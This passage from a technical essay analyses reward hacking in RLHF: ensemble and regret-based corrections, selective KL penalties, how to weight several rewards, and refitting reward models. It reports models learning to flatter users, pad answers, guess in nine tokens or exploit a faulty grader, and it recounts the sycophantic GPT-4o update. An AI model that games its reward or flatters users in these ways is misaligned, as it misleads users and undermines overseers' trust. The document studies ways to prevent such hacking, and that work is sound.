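The guarantee also fails if the margin leaves out some of the error. A standard error covers chance variation in a finite sample but not a bias that the raters share. Similarly, Eisenstein and colleagues object that when Zhu and colleagues (2023) optimise against the worst reward in a calculated range, the range reflects the limited number of comparisons but not the uncertainty in what the reward model learned from pretraining. The spread of an ensemble is not a confidence interval either, so a developer who treats it as one can't rely on the guarantee.

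### Penalising only the doubtful samples

Instead of discounting doubtful scores, a developer can apply the KL penalty only to the outputs that have them. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, do this for models that generate images. They train on one reward and use two other reward models only as a check. For each image they calculate

share of the batch it beats on the training reward − average share it beats on the other two

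If an image beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 30% and 40% on the other two, the result is 0.60. The method penalises only the tenth or so of images with the highest results. It targets suspiciously high scores, so it doesn't penalise images that the training reward underrates.

GARDO also periodically replaces the reference policy with the current one and gives extra credit to good images that differ from others in their group. The table shows results for two tasks, rendering text correctly and following instructions about objects and their arrangement. HPSv3 is a model of human preferences that was not used in training. The two GRPO rows show results without the division by the group's standard deviation.

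| Training | Text score | HPSv3 | Object score | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| GRPO, KL penalty on all images | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO without the diversity credit | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

With selective penalties, the model learned the task about as well as with no penalty and lost much less image quality. But He and colleagues overstate their results when they claim that penalising a tenth of the images is enough to prevent reward hacking. Without the diversity credit, the HPSv3 score fell below the starting model's on both tasks, and on the object task it fell below even with the full method. Two of the other measures they report as unseen, for aesthetics and general preference, come from the same models that decide which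 images to penalise, so they are weaker evidence.

The method needs other reward models whose errors differ from those of the training reward. Such models are easier to obtain when the training reward checks only whether text is legible than when it is already a broad model of human preference.

### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

A developer with only one reward model can look for another warning sign. If a tiny change in the output makes the score jump, while true quality usually changes gradually, the jump is probably an error. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* builds on this idea. Its method steers training away from sharp peaks by maximising

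expected learned reward − γ × (length of the reward's gradient)²

where the gradient shows how the expected reward responds to small changes in the policy's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the effect of the new term, the method calculates the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, and calculates the gradient again. In one experiment this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small addition to the 7.4 seconds spent generating outputs.

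The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter policy trained with a reward model for general instructions, and a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained on school mathematics using scores from another language model. The scoring model was given the correct answers, but odd formatting could still make it score responses wrongly.

| Training | Win rate on instructions | Correct mathematics answers |
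|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.3% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 59.2% | 67.8% |

The mathematics result is the stronger evidence because a fixed check counted the correct answers. In the instruction-following test, GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preferences used to train the reward model and judged the final responses, so the test would not reveal any bias in its judgments.

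The theory behind the method assumes that outputs vary continuously and that true quality never changes abruptly. Text doesn't vary continuously, and the second assumption is doubtful in mathematics, the task where the method did best, because a single wrong digit can ruin an answer. The researchers warn that the method may favour flat regions where the reward model is wrong. A mild bonus for flattery across many kinds of answer could produce such a region.

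The same work helps explain the effect of GARDO's reference policy resets. In the exact solution, resetting the reference after each of i training rounds is equivalent to dividing β by i, so resets should only weaken the penalty. Yet for a 1-billion-parameter model learning to summarise, resets raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed value of β matched that. The researchers attribute the difference to flatter regions that the policy reaches late in each round. Part of GARDO's success may therefore come from its resets rather than its choice of which images to penalise.

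### When worst-case caution goes too far

Taking the lowest of five scores is a mild form of worst-case reasoning. Distributionally robust optimisation goes further by scoring a policy on its worst result over a range of plausible rewards. Wang, Liu and Blanchet argue that this is too cautious and propose minimising the worst regret instead. Regret is how far the chosen policy falls short of the best policy for the same plausible reward.

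Suppose the true scores for a prompt may differ from the learned ones by at most δ in total. The worst case for a policy is that the whole error falls on its most likely output, so ordinary worst-case training maximises

average learned reward − δ × (probability of the most likely output)

The worst regret is instead

δ + largest value of (learned reward − δ × probability) over all outputs − average learned reward

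This quantity is large when the policy assigns a low probability to a high-scoring output, because the policy would then forgo the most reward if that output were even better than its score.

The two rules give different policies for the three outputs from the first section. The terse answer A has a learned reward of 0, the fuller answer B has 1, and the flattering answer C has 2. Neither rule uses the reference probabilities.

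| δ | Policy with the best worst case (A, B, C) | Policy with the smallest worst regret (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0%, 50%, 50% | 0%, 25%, 75% |
| 4 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 8%, 33%, 58% |

At δ = 4, the ordinary rule gives the learned reward no weight, so it treats all three outputs alike. The regret rule reduces the reward's weight but keeps the outputs in the same order.

In training, the regret rule becomes a bonus for outputs that have a high score but a low current probability. The allowance for error, δ, grows with the KL divergence from the reference policy. The best gold reward during training was 1.43 with the regret rule, compared with 1.27 in the earlier GRPO run, which used no correction, and 0.79 with the ordinary worst-case method.

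These results are weaker evidence against an ensemble discount, because an ensemble can single out the outputs its models disagree on. Both rules in the table apply the same δ to every output for a prompt, whether or not the reward model has seen anything like it. The regret rule can't single out doubtful outputs either. If C's score is wrong because of flattery, the policy still produces C 58% of the time at δ = 4, and a rare exploit with a high score would earn a bonus.

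### Errors that every reward model shares

A 2026 theorem by Monteiro Paes and colleagues supports averaging reward models when the models' errors are independent and average to zero. For a fixed β, the quality lost by training on a flawed reward is at most proportional to the reward's root-mean-square error over the reference policy's outputs. Under those conditions, the loss from using the mean of k models shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, so going from one model to a hundred would cut it to about a tenth. The theorem does not cover taking the minimum or subtracting the variance, and the researchers leave systematic bias to future work.

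A simple calculation shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose each reward model's error has two independent parts, one common to all the models and one peculiar to each, both with a variance of 0.25. The error variance of the mean of k models is then

0.25 + 0.25/k

which is 0.50 for one model, 0.30 for five and never less than 0.25. If true quality has a variance of 1, the regression rule from an earlier section gives the reward a weight of 0.67 with one model, 0.77 with five and 0.80 with any very large number. A developer can estimate the individual part from how much the models differ. The common part leaves no trace in their disagreement.

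Eisenstein and colleagues found several errors that ensemble members shared. As with jargon in the earlier experiment, raters of a helpful assistant had not favoured lists, which made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers. After training on an ensemble, the policy formatted about half of its answers as lists. Summaries became twice as long, although raters had only slightly preferred longer ones. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which left less to get wrong. Policies trained on individual members mostly did the same things, so combining the members could not have helped.

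The researchers suggest that the models all extrapolate in the same wrong direction once the policy's answers fall outside the range that was rated. Suppose five models have learned that each extra hundred words adds 0.18, 0.19, 0.20, 0.21 or 0.22 to the reward, but extra words are actually worthless. An answer with 2,000 unnecessary words gets an average bonus of 4.0, and the standard deviation between the models is only 0.28. Subtracting half the variance reduces the bonus to 3.96. The discounted bonus keeps growing until the answer has 100,000 unnecessary words.

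Discounting the reward where reward models disagree catches errors that vary from one model to the next, but misses any bias that all the raters or all the models share. Adding more models to the ensemble doesn't solve this, nor does checking the policy with a reward model fitted to the same ratings. Eisenstein and colleagues found less reward hacking when they judged their reinforcement-learning results with a larger model trained on those ratings than with a language model that had never been trained on them.

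## The weight of a learned reward among several rewards

Developers today rarely train on a learned reward alone. They commonly add together learned preference scores, verifiable rewards, another language model's grades against a written list of criteria (a rubric), and rewards for safety or brevity. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the signals for ChatGPT cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's published rules for model behaviour, and liked by users.

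In such a sum, w acts as an exchange rate between the rewards. If the main reward has a weight of 1 and a learned reward has a weight of 0.5, the policy raises its total reward whenever it gives up less than half a point of the main reward for a full point of the learned one.

### When a small change in weight changes the output

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. Output A is blunt and honest, B is tactful and honest, and C praises the plan. The main reward gives A and B 2 points each and C 1. A second reward, fitted to users' reactions, gives A 0, B 1 and C 3. The reference policy produces A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and β is 0.1. If the second reward has weight w, the exact solution is as follows.

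| w | A (blunt) | B (tactful) | C (flattering) | Average user score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 33% | under 0.1% | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 21% | 79% | 0.1% | 0.79 |
| 0.4 | 3% | 92% | 4% | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 74% | 25% | 1.49 |
| 0.6 | 0.1% | 29% | 71% | 2.42 |

The user score is useful because the main reward doesn't distinguish tact from bluntness. Up to a weight w of about 0.4, it mostly moves probability from A to B. But C's user score is two points higher than B's and its main reward is one point lower, so C has the higher total once w exceeds 0.5. As w rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the policy changes from tactful to flattering, and the average user score more than doubles.

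Adding a reward also weakens the others, even if nobody lowers their weights. Take the normal model from the section on the optimal weight, give both rewards a standard deviation of 1, and let ρ be their correlation over the reference policy's outputs. At a fixed distance from that policy, the main reward keeps this fraction of the gain it would have had alone:

(1 + wρ) / √(1 + w² + 2wρ)

With w = 1, the main reward gains 71% as much as it would if optimized alone when the rewards are unrelated, and 50% as much when their correlation is −0.5. With that negative correlation, w = 2 leaves the main reward with no gain. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's account of employees, in which pay for one task draws effort away from another.

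### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI blamed this kind of weakening for the failure of an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The Chatbot Arena votes described earlier also tended to favour agreement.

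OpenAI's account is valuable because the company could see the whole training process, but the account can't establish how much of the flattery came from the new reward. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It doesn't give the reward weights before or after the update, and it reports no run that left out only the thumbs data. Without that comparison, nobody outside the company can say whether halving the new reward's weight would have prevented the problem.

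OpenAI's first explanation was also slightly different. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum, quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI said it had given too much importance to users' immediate reactions and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops. OpenAI was faulting the measure as well as its weight. If the measure was the main fault, checking whether users were still satisfied a month later might have helped more than lowering w.

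Before release, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users and judged it partly by their thumbs ratings, so a bias in those ratings could raise both the training reward and the test result. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the user results. The remedies it lists concern testing, launch decisions and communication, and don't include a new rule for weighting user feedback.

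### Limiting a preference reward by time

When the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with reinforcement learning, it relied mainly on verifiable rewards, according to its 2025 paper on the model. It used learned preference rewards only for a short period late in training, because longer training on them risked reward hacking.

Using a learned reward for only part of training amounts to stopping early for that reward while the others continue. If d, the square root of the KL divergence, grows in proportion to training steps, as it did for Gao and colleagues, a learned reward that is active for a quarter of the steps might move the policy about a quarter as far as one active throughout. A time limit can also work where a lower weight fails, because GRPO's standardisation can scale a small reward back up to full size but doesn't change how many steps the reward is active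 for.

DeepSeek's schedule is evidence that a leading developer considered prolonged training on preference rewards risky. It doesn't show that a short phase at full weight is better than a long phase at a low weight. To find out, a developer would have to train the same model both ways, with the same data and other rewards, and compare the results using a trusted measure.

### Choosing a target score and letting training find the weight

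In the business-plan example, a developer would need to know that the best weight is close to 0.37. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) avoid choosing the weight directly. They look for each reward's "proxy point", the score above which quality falls as the reward rises, and train the policy to reach that score but not exceed it.

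Researchers trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured how closely the line matched the wording of a reference reply. The other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. The researchers approximated true quality with an average of other measures of text quality and diversity. When they trained on either reward alone, quality rose and then fell. With both rewards, quality peaked at different scores than it had with each alone, so a developer can't safely find the target for each reward separately. They estimated the best pair of scores by fitting a surface to several runs, none of which had reached that pair.

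One version of the method keeps the policy as close as possible to the reference policy while the average of each reward meets its target. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Update the policy to increase the sum of μᵢ × (reward i), minus the KL divergence.
2. Raise each weight μᵢ if its reward is below target, and lower it if its reward is above.

With a single reward, the solution is the familiar π*, and μ equals w/β. The target therefore selects a point on the same path that a developer could reach by adjusting the weight or stopping early, but a target score can be easier to set than a weight. In the business-plan example, a target of 1 for the average user score gives a weight of 0.37, and B appears 93% of the time. If the developer doubled the target by mistake, C would appear about half the time, compared with 98% of the time if they doubled the weight.

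Moskovitz and colleagues distinguish minimum targets from exact ones. With a minimum target, the weight falls to zero once the policy meets it, but other rewards can still push the score up. With an exact target, the weight can become negative and pull the score back down. Both kinds of target apply to an average, so an average user score of 1 could come from B every time or from a mixture of A and C. The other terms in the objective have to rule out the mixture.

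They report that stopping at the proxy points improved quality, and propose a way to search for those points within a single run. Both approaches need trusted judgements during training. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a reward model built from a large language model. To find the target, it trains policies on that reward model without a KL penalty and plots their gold reward. A developer who has already done that could instead stop the original run at its best checkpoint, so the method makes most sense when several rewards peak at different times.

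*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses targets for a different purpose. It maximises a primary reward and sets minimum standards for the others, which prevents the policy from trading away safety for helpfulness, for example. But it puts no ceiling on the primary reward, so the policy can still exploit an error in that reward.

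### Normalising each reward separately

Even with targets, the scale of each reward matters. A preference score that ranges over 8 points can outweigh a correctness reward that is either 0 or 1. MO-GRPO standardises each reward within its group of outputs before adding the rewards together. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does the same and then rescales the sums across the whole batch, which leaves the balance between the rewards unchanged.

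Normalising each reward separately can cancel a developer's weights or make them effective, depending on whether the developer applies them before or after normalisation. Suppose a group has four outputs, and the developer gives the preference score a weight of 0.1 so that it counts for little.

| Output | Correctness | Preference score | Plain weighted sum | Weight applied before normalising | Weight applied after |
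|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.41 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 0.4 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.41 | −0.86 |

If the developer multiplies the preference score by 0.1 before normalisation, normalisation cancels the 0.1, and a wrong answer that raters would like (output 4) scores higher than a correct one that they wouldn't (output 1). If the developer applies the weight after normalisation, as in GDPO, both correct answers still score higher than the wrong ones. The preference score also keeps its weight of a tenth in groups where every answer is wrong and correctness contributes nothing.

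Normalising the total also discards information. With two outputs and two yes-or-no rewards, totals of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, although the second pair differs on both rewards. GDPO normalises each reward separately, which gives the second pair twice the advantage. Liu and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned to call software tools in a required format. With GDPO, the model reached 32.8% accuracy and used the right format 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% under GRPO. Omitting the division by the standard deviation preserves a developer's scaling, but in this test accuracy was only 29.3% and the model never learned the format.

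Lowering a reward's weight may change a model's behaviour less than a developer expects, even when normalisation does not cancel the change. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Cutting the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers to hard competition problems by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased that share.

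If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a short answer gets a reward of w, shortening an answer raises the expected total reward whenever it lowers the chance of being correct by less than w. With w at 0.5, shortening helps unless it lowers accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. Few problems are that sensitive to length, so cutting w from 1 to 0.5 changes the best choice on hardly any of them.

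### When the easier reward takes over

More worryingly, the same comparison shows that the second reward can favor giving up on hard problems. Let p be the chance that a serious attempt solves a problem, and suppose a shortcut always earns the second reward but never solves anything. The serious attempt earns p on average and the shortcut earns w, so the serious attempt scores higher only if w is below p. If the model solves a problem one time in ten, a weight of 0.2 makes the shortcut the better policy.

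Li and colleagues study this case in the multi-reward hacking paper discussed earlier. They prove that if two rewards count equally and the second is easier to get, an idealised version of GRPO always ends up with the shortcut, even if the policy mostly makes serious attempts at first. Part of the result follows directly from the objective, because with equal weights the shortcut earns more on average. If training followed the average reward exactly, lowering w below p would solve the problem.

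Under GRPO, however, a low weight may not be enough. Suppose eight attempts all fail and one is a shortcut. The shortcut gets a reward of w and the rest get 0, so after standardisation the shortcut has an advantage of 2.65 for any positive w. If a serious attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.1, eight serious attempts all fail 43% of the time, so a group often contains no success with a higher reward than the shortcut. Li and colleagues calculated the largest weight at which training still favours serious attempts in groups of eight.

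| Chance of solving (p) | Exact average reward | GRPO, starting from 85% serious attempts | GRPO, starting from 60% shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | any weight below 1 | any weight below 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | none found |

GRPO tolerates larger weights than the exact calculation does on easy problems, but only smaller ones on hard problems. In the bottom right-hand cell, even a weight of 0.001 led to the shortcut. A training set usually mixes easy and hard problems, so no single weight is safe for all of them.

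They trained Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters. In one mathematics setting, the second reward went to answers under 200 tokens. In another, it went to any negative final answer, to imitate a faulty grader. Only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter model. "Solved" is the share of new problems the model got right in at least one of four attempts.

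| Training reward | Brevity: solved | Brevity: average tokens | Negative answers: solved | Share of answers that were negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.6% | 497 | 7.6% | 0.5% |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 63.4% | 3.9% |
| Equal sum | 22.0% | 9 | 4.1% | 100% |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 other | 21.3% | 9 | 61.6% | 4.1% |
| MO-GRPO | 21.7% | 9 | 2.1% | 100% |
| Target of 50% for the other reward | 22.2% | 9 | 4.0% | 91.9% |
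| Other reward only if correct | 58.1% | 175 | 63.2% | 4.1% |

Most of the methods produced a policy that either stopped reasoning and guessed in nine tokens or gave a negative answer to everything. A weight of 0.1 prevented the second failure in this model, but in the 1.7-billion-parameter model every weight from 0.1 to 0.5 led to nearly 100% negative answers. A weight tuned on one model could therefore be wrong for another. A KL penalty didn't help in the brevity setting either. With β at 0.01 the policy still collapsed, and with β at 1 it hardly learned anything.

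Results were similar on program-writing tasks. When the second reward was for programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds, adding the rewards with equal weight reduced the 4-billion-parameter model's share of solved problems from 59.3% to 35.0%.

These are severe tests. The 200-token limit was well below the average answer length even after training on correctness alone, so the brevity reward conflicted with most good answers. Liu and colleagues used a limit of 4,000 tokens, and the plain sum lowered three models' accuracy on the hardest problems by 5 to 9 points. Li and colleagues also chose an awkward target for their version of constrained RLHF, requiring at least half of the answers to be negative when about one in twenty should have been. That run shows what happens when a developer sets the wrong target, but it provides little evidence about a target set where quality peaks.

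Another danger is that lowering a weight after a collapse may not reverse it. In the brevity run with a target, once more than half of the answers were short, the weight on brevity fell to zero within about twenty steps, and training continued on correctness alone. The policy still finished with nine-token guesses, because it was producing so few reasoned answers that the correctness reward had almost nothing to reinforce.

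### Rewarding the extra only when the main task succeeds

The last row of the table shows the remedy that Li and colleagues propose. They pay the second reward only if the answer is correct:

correctness × (1 + λ × brevity) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a short correct answer earns 1, a long correct answer earns 0.5, and a wrong answer earns 0. Liu and colleagues had tested a similar rule, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The two rules are equivalent under plain GRPO, because standardising the rewards removes the factor of two. The next table gives their results on problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition.

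| Training | Correct | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length reward for every short answer | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, length reward for every short answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Rewarding short answers only when they are correct lets the policy write at length where length is useful. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and a long answer to a hard problem is right 30% of the time and a short one 10%. If every short answer earns an extra w, the policy should write a long answer only when w is below 0.2. If only correct short answers earn w, a short answer is worth 0.1 × (1 + w) on average, which is less than the long answer's 0.3 for any w below 2. The effect of changing the weight also became more predictable under this condition. The share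 of overlong answers rose steadily as Liu and colleagues lowered the weight from 1 to 0.25.

A stricter rule gives no reward unless an output passes every check. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) defines the reward as the lowest of three yes-or-no scores for format, length and diversity. This leaves no weights to choose, and success on one check can't make up for failure on another. The rule works only if the starting policy already passes every check fairly often. If an output passes each of three independent checks half the time, a group of eight will contain no complete success 34% of the time, so GRPO gets no training signal from it. Li and colleagues tried the same rule on correctness and brevity. Their 4-billion-parameter model again collapsed to nine-token guesses, because long correct answers, the most likely route to better reasoning, received no reward.

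The rewards in the experiments by Li and by Liu were all fixed checks. The same arithmetic would apply to a learned preference score in a group where every answer is wrong, but errors in the score would be a further problem. Giving the score only to correct answers would stop the policy from earning it with attractive wrong ones, but the policy could still exploit a bias towards length or flattery among correct answers.

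This remedy also depends on knowing which reward deserves priority. Li and colleagues train briefly on each reward alone and choose the one that moves the policy least, measured by KL divergence per token. In their tests on Qwen models, this always picked correctness, and the other reward moved the policy between 2.8 and 23 times as far. They caution that a small movement doesn't guarantee a good reward. In their simplified model, the method picks the reward for whichever behaviour was already more common. If the reference policy often flatters users, a score that rewards flattery could move it very little and be selected. Requests for personal advice, where GPT-4o's flattery did much of its harm, seldom have an answer key that could provide a correctness reward to prioritise instead.

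## Refitting the reward model versus committing to a lower weight

A developer who expects errors in the learned reward can repair the reward model during training instead of lowering its weight. The policy trains for a while, people rate its current outputs, and the developer refits the reward model before training continues. This is the strongest alternative to a lower weight because it addresses the most likely cause of the fall in true quality. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that the first reward model learns from the initial model's outputs, which mostly have low rewards. Its scores therefore become unreliable for the high-reward outputs that training later produces.

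Refitting uses new ratings of the outputs the policy now produces. In the three-output example from the first section, 1,000 outputs from the reference policy include about 50 copies of the flattering answer C, while 1,000 from the policy trained at w/β = 2 include about 520. If C's extra point came from chance errors in the first batch of ratings, refitting on the second batch would probably remove it.

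### What repeated rounds could add

Gao and colleagues used their single-round curve for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. A round then adds (d/k) × (a − c·log(d/k)) to the gold reward, and k of them add

d × (a − c·log d + c·log k)

The last term, c·d·log k, is the gain from refitting. The table uses the invented values from earlier, a = 0.8 and c = 0.3, and keeps d at 5.3, the value at which a single round peaks. It also assumes each round needs 10,000 new ratings.

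| Rounds | Ratings | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1.59 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 2.69 |
| 4 | 40,000 | 3.79 |
| 8 | 80,000 | 4.89 |
| 16 | 160,000 | 5.99 |

Each doubling adds 1.10, but costs as many ratings as all the earlier rounds together. The first refit is therefore much the best value.

The estimate rests on two assumptions that Gao and colleagues did not test. One is that a and c stay the same in every round. If they did, four rounds, each run to its own peak, would gain four times as much as one, so the fourth would have to improve an already good policy as much as the first improved the original. The other is that distances add up across rounds. They may not when refitting matters most, because a policy that unlearns flattery moves partly back towards where it started.

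The formula must also fail when the rounds are very short, because its slope is infinite at zero distance. If the gold reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, no policy at d = 5.3 can gain more than about 7.5, but the formula gives a larger gain after 41 rounds. Even where the formula holds, refitting doesn't change the coefficient *a*, and Gao and colleagues attribute the part of the shortfall caused by random error to *a*.

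### Evidence from online training

Offline RLHF trains on a fixed set of ratings. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) defines online RLHF as repeated rounds of sampling outputs from the current policy, collecting new preferences, and updating both the reward model and the policy.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, reports an online method for training Gemma models that matched offline RLHF on 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000. Besides refitting the reward model, the method models its uncertainty, uses that uncertainty to guide exploration, and adds a small positive nudge to every training signal. The tenfold saving therefore can't be credited to refitting alone. The number of labels saved also does not directly measure how far a policy can train before true quality falls.

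Asghari and colleagues extrapolate that a million online labels would match a billion offline ones. This would require each tenfold increase in online labels to have the same effect as a roughly 150-fold increase in offline labels. The extrapolation is untested, so it isn't yet a sound basis for planning a budget.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes large, high-quality sets of preferences as expensive and slow to collect, and *RLHF Deciphered* says the same about repeated rounds of collection. Online training also needs raters to be available during the run. Using a lower weight requires no new ratings and no pause in training.

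### When refitting settles on too high a weight

Economists have studied a different problem with refitting, which arises when people change their behaviour in response to the rule. For example, if a search engine ranks websites by their text, the sites' owners adjust the text to rank higher. The engine can re-estimate how text relates to quality and update its ranking, but the owners will then adjust again. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2021) ask where this process ends and whether the engine could do better.

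In their model, each site has a true quality η and a gaming ability γ. The designer observes a measure x and assigns the site a rating of s·x plus a constant, where s is the weight on the data. (Frankel and Kartik call it β, which here means the KL coefficient.) Owners respond to the weight, so the measure becomes

x = η + m·s·γ

where m is how easy the measure is to manipulate. The designer wants the rating to be close to η and loses the squared difference. If quality and gaming ability are unrelated, and the designer chooses the best constant, the average loss is

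(1 − s)² × (variance of η) + m² × s⁴ × (variance of γ)

The first part is the loss from ignoring real differences in quality. The second grows with the fourth power of s because the weight both encourages gaming and passes the gamed part of x into the rating.

Let m and both variances equal 1. A designer who collects data before anyone has a reason to game finds that x equals η and sets s to 1. Once owners respond, a regression of quality on the new data has a slope of 1/(1 + s²), or 0.5. Refitting s to that slope reduces gaming, so the next regression gives 0.80, and later ones give 0.61, 0.73 and 0.65. The process settles at the fixed point, 0.68, where the weight equals the slope in the data it produces.

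The best weight is lower. The table divides the loss into the part due to what the designer can't learn from the data and the part due to her not making the best use of it.

| Weight s | Slope in the resulting data | Loss from poor information | Loss from misusing it | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
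| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

At the fixed point, the designer makes the best use of the data, so lowering the weight slightly makes her use of it only negligibly worse. But it immediately reduces gaming, which makes the data more informative. The designer has to commit to 0.59 because, once owners have acted, she will want to raise the weight to 0.74 to make better use of the data. Baker's employer lowers a piece rate to avoid paying for misdirected effort, whereas this designer doesn't care about the effort and lowers the weight only to keep the measure accurate.

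Committing to a lower weight reduces the loss modestly, by about 9% in this case. When quality and gaming ability are unrelated, the best weight is at least 79% of the fixed point, however easy gaming is. Commitment can matter far more if the worst sites game the most. But the best weight can then exceed 1, because gaming narrows the visible gap between good and bad sites and a larger weight restores it.

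Frankel and Kartik also identify cases where the advice fails. If everyone games equally, everyone's x rises by the same amount and the designer loses no information. If gaming ability is itself valuable, as when a student's talent for test preparation predicts later success, stronger incentives reveal more of it. With m = 1 and equal variances, the best weight is above the fixed point when gaming ability counts for more than 38% of what the designer wants to know.

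### Refitting that never settles

Refitting may not even reach the fixed point. If m is 3 in the example above, a designer who refits to the latest data ends up alternating between weights of 0.87 and 0.13. At 0.87 the loss is 5.2, five times the loss from ignoring the data. Committing to a weight of one third gives a loss of 0.56.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, found the same alternation in a simulation with three behaviours, where the most informative behaviour was also the easiest to fake. Refitting to all past rounds converged slowly. Their method estimates in advance how hard each behaviour is to fake and shifts weight towards the harder ones.

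| Rule | Squared error after people respond |
|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 3,961 |
| After 1 refit | 626 |
| After 3 refits | 4.4 |
| After 100 refits | 2.1 |
| After 1,000 refits | 1.96 |
| Rule that anticipates manipulation | 1.94 |

With enough rounds, refitting became almost as accurate as anticipation, so anticipation's main advantage was avoiding the very poor early rounds. The two also work well together. When the researchers gave their method badly wrong manipulation costs, its error was 10.8, and two refits reduced that to 2.5.

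They then tested the method on 1,557 people in Kenya, using a phone app that paid participants if their phone use resembled, for example, a high earner's. The rule that accounted for manipulation classified people more accurately than standard rules did. Telling participants how the rule worked reduced the accuracy of standard rules by 23% on average, compared with about 8% for the new rule.

### Whether the lower weight carries over to training

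The analogy is inexact because a language model has no fixed true type for the developer to discover. The closest match for gaming ability is how much room a task leaves for inflating the score. Requests for personal advice leave more room than arithmetic because the model can flatter the user. Suppose a developer uses average reward-model scores to decide which tasks need more work. The ranking of tasks would stay the same if training inflated every average equally, but if it inflates advice more, the ranking increasingly reflects which tasks are easy to exploit.

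Frankel and Kartik's result suggests that training with less weight on the score would then keep it more useful as a measurement. But their designer uses the same number, s, to set the incentive and to convert the data into a rating. A developer can train with one weight and interpret the scores with another, so only the loss from poor information remains.

When the score serves only as a training signal, the argument for setting the weight below the fixed point no longer applies. As shown in the section on the optimal weight, the best w equals the slope of true quality on the learned reward, measured over the trained policy's own outputs, provided that distance is actually undesirable and training reaches π*. This w is also a fixed point in Frankel and Kartik's sense. In their model, the regression does not account for how behaviour changes with the weight. For a policy of the form π*, the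 covariance in the slope's numerator is exactly the rate at which quality changes with w/β, so the regression already includes the policy's response.

A developer who refits could still fail to find that point. With reward A from the five-output example and β = 0.1, the slope over the reference policy's outputs is 0.96. Training from the reference policy with that weight produces so many of the overrated rare outputs that the new slope is −1.7. A developer who responds by dropping the reward returns to the reference policy, measures 0.96 again, and repeats the cycle. Starting at 0.96 and moving the weight only a third of the way towards each new slope gives 0.08, 0.36 and then 0.45, the best weight.

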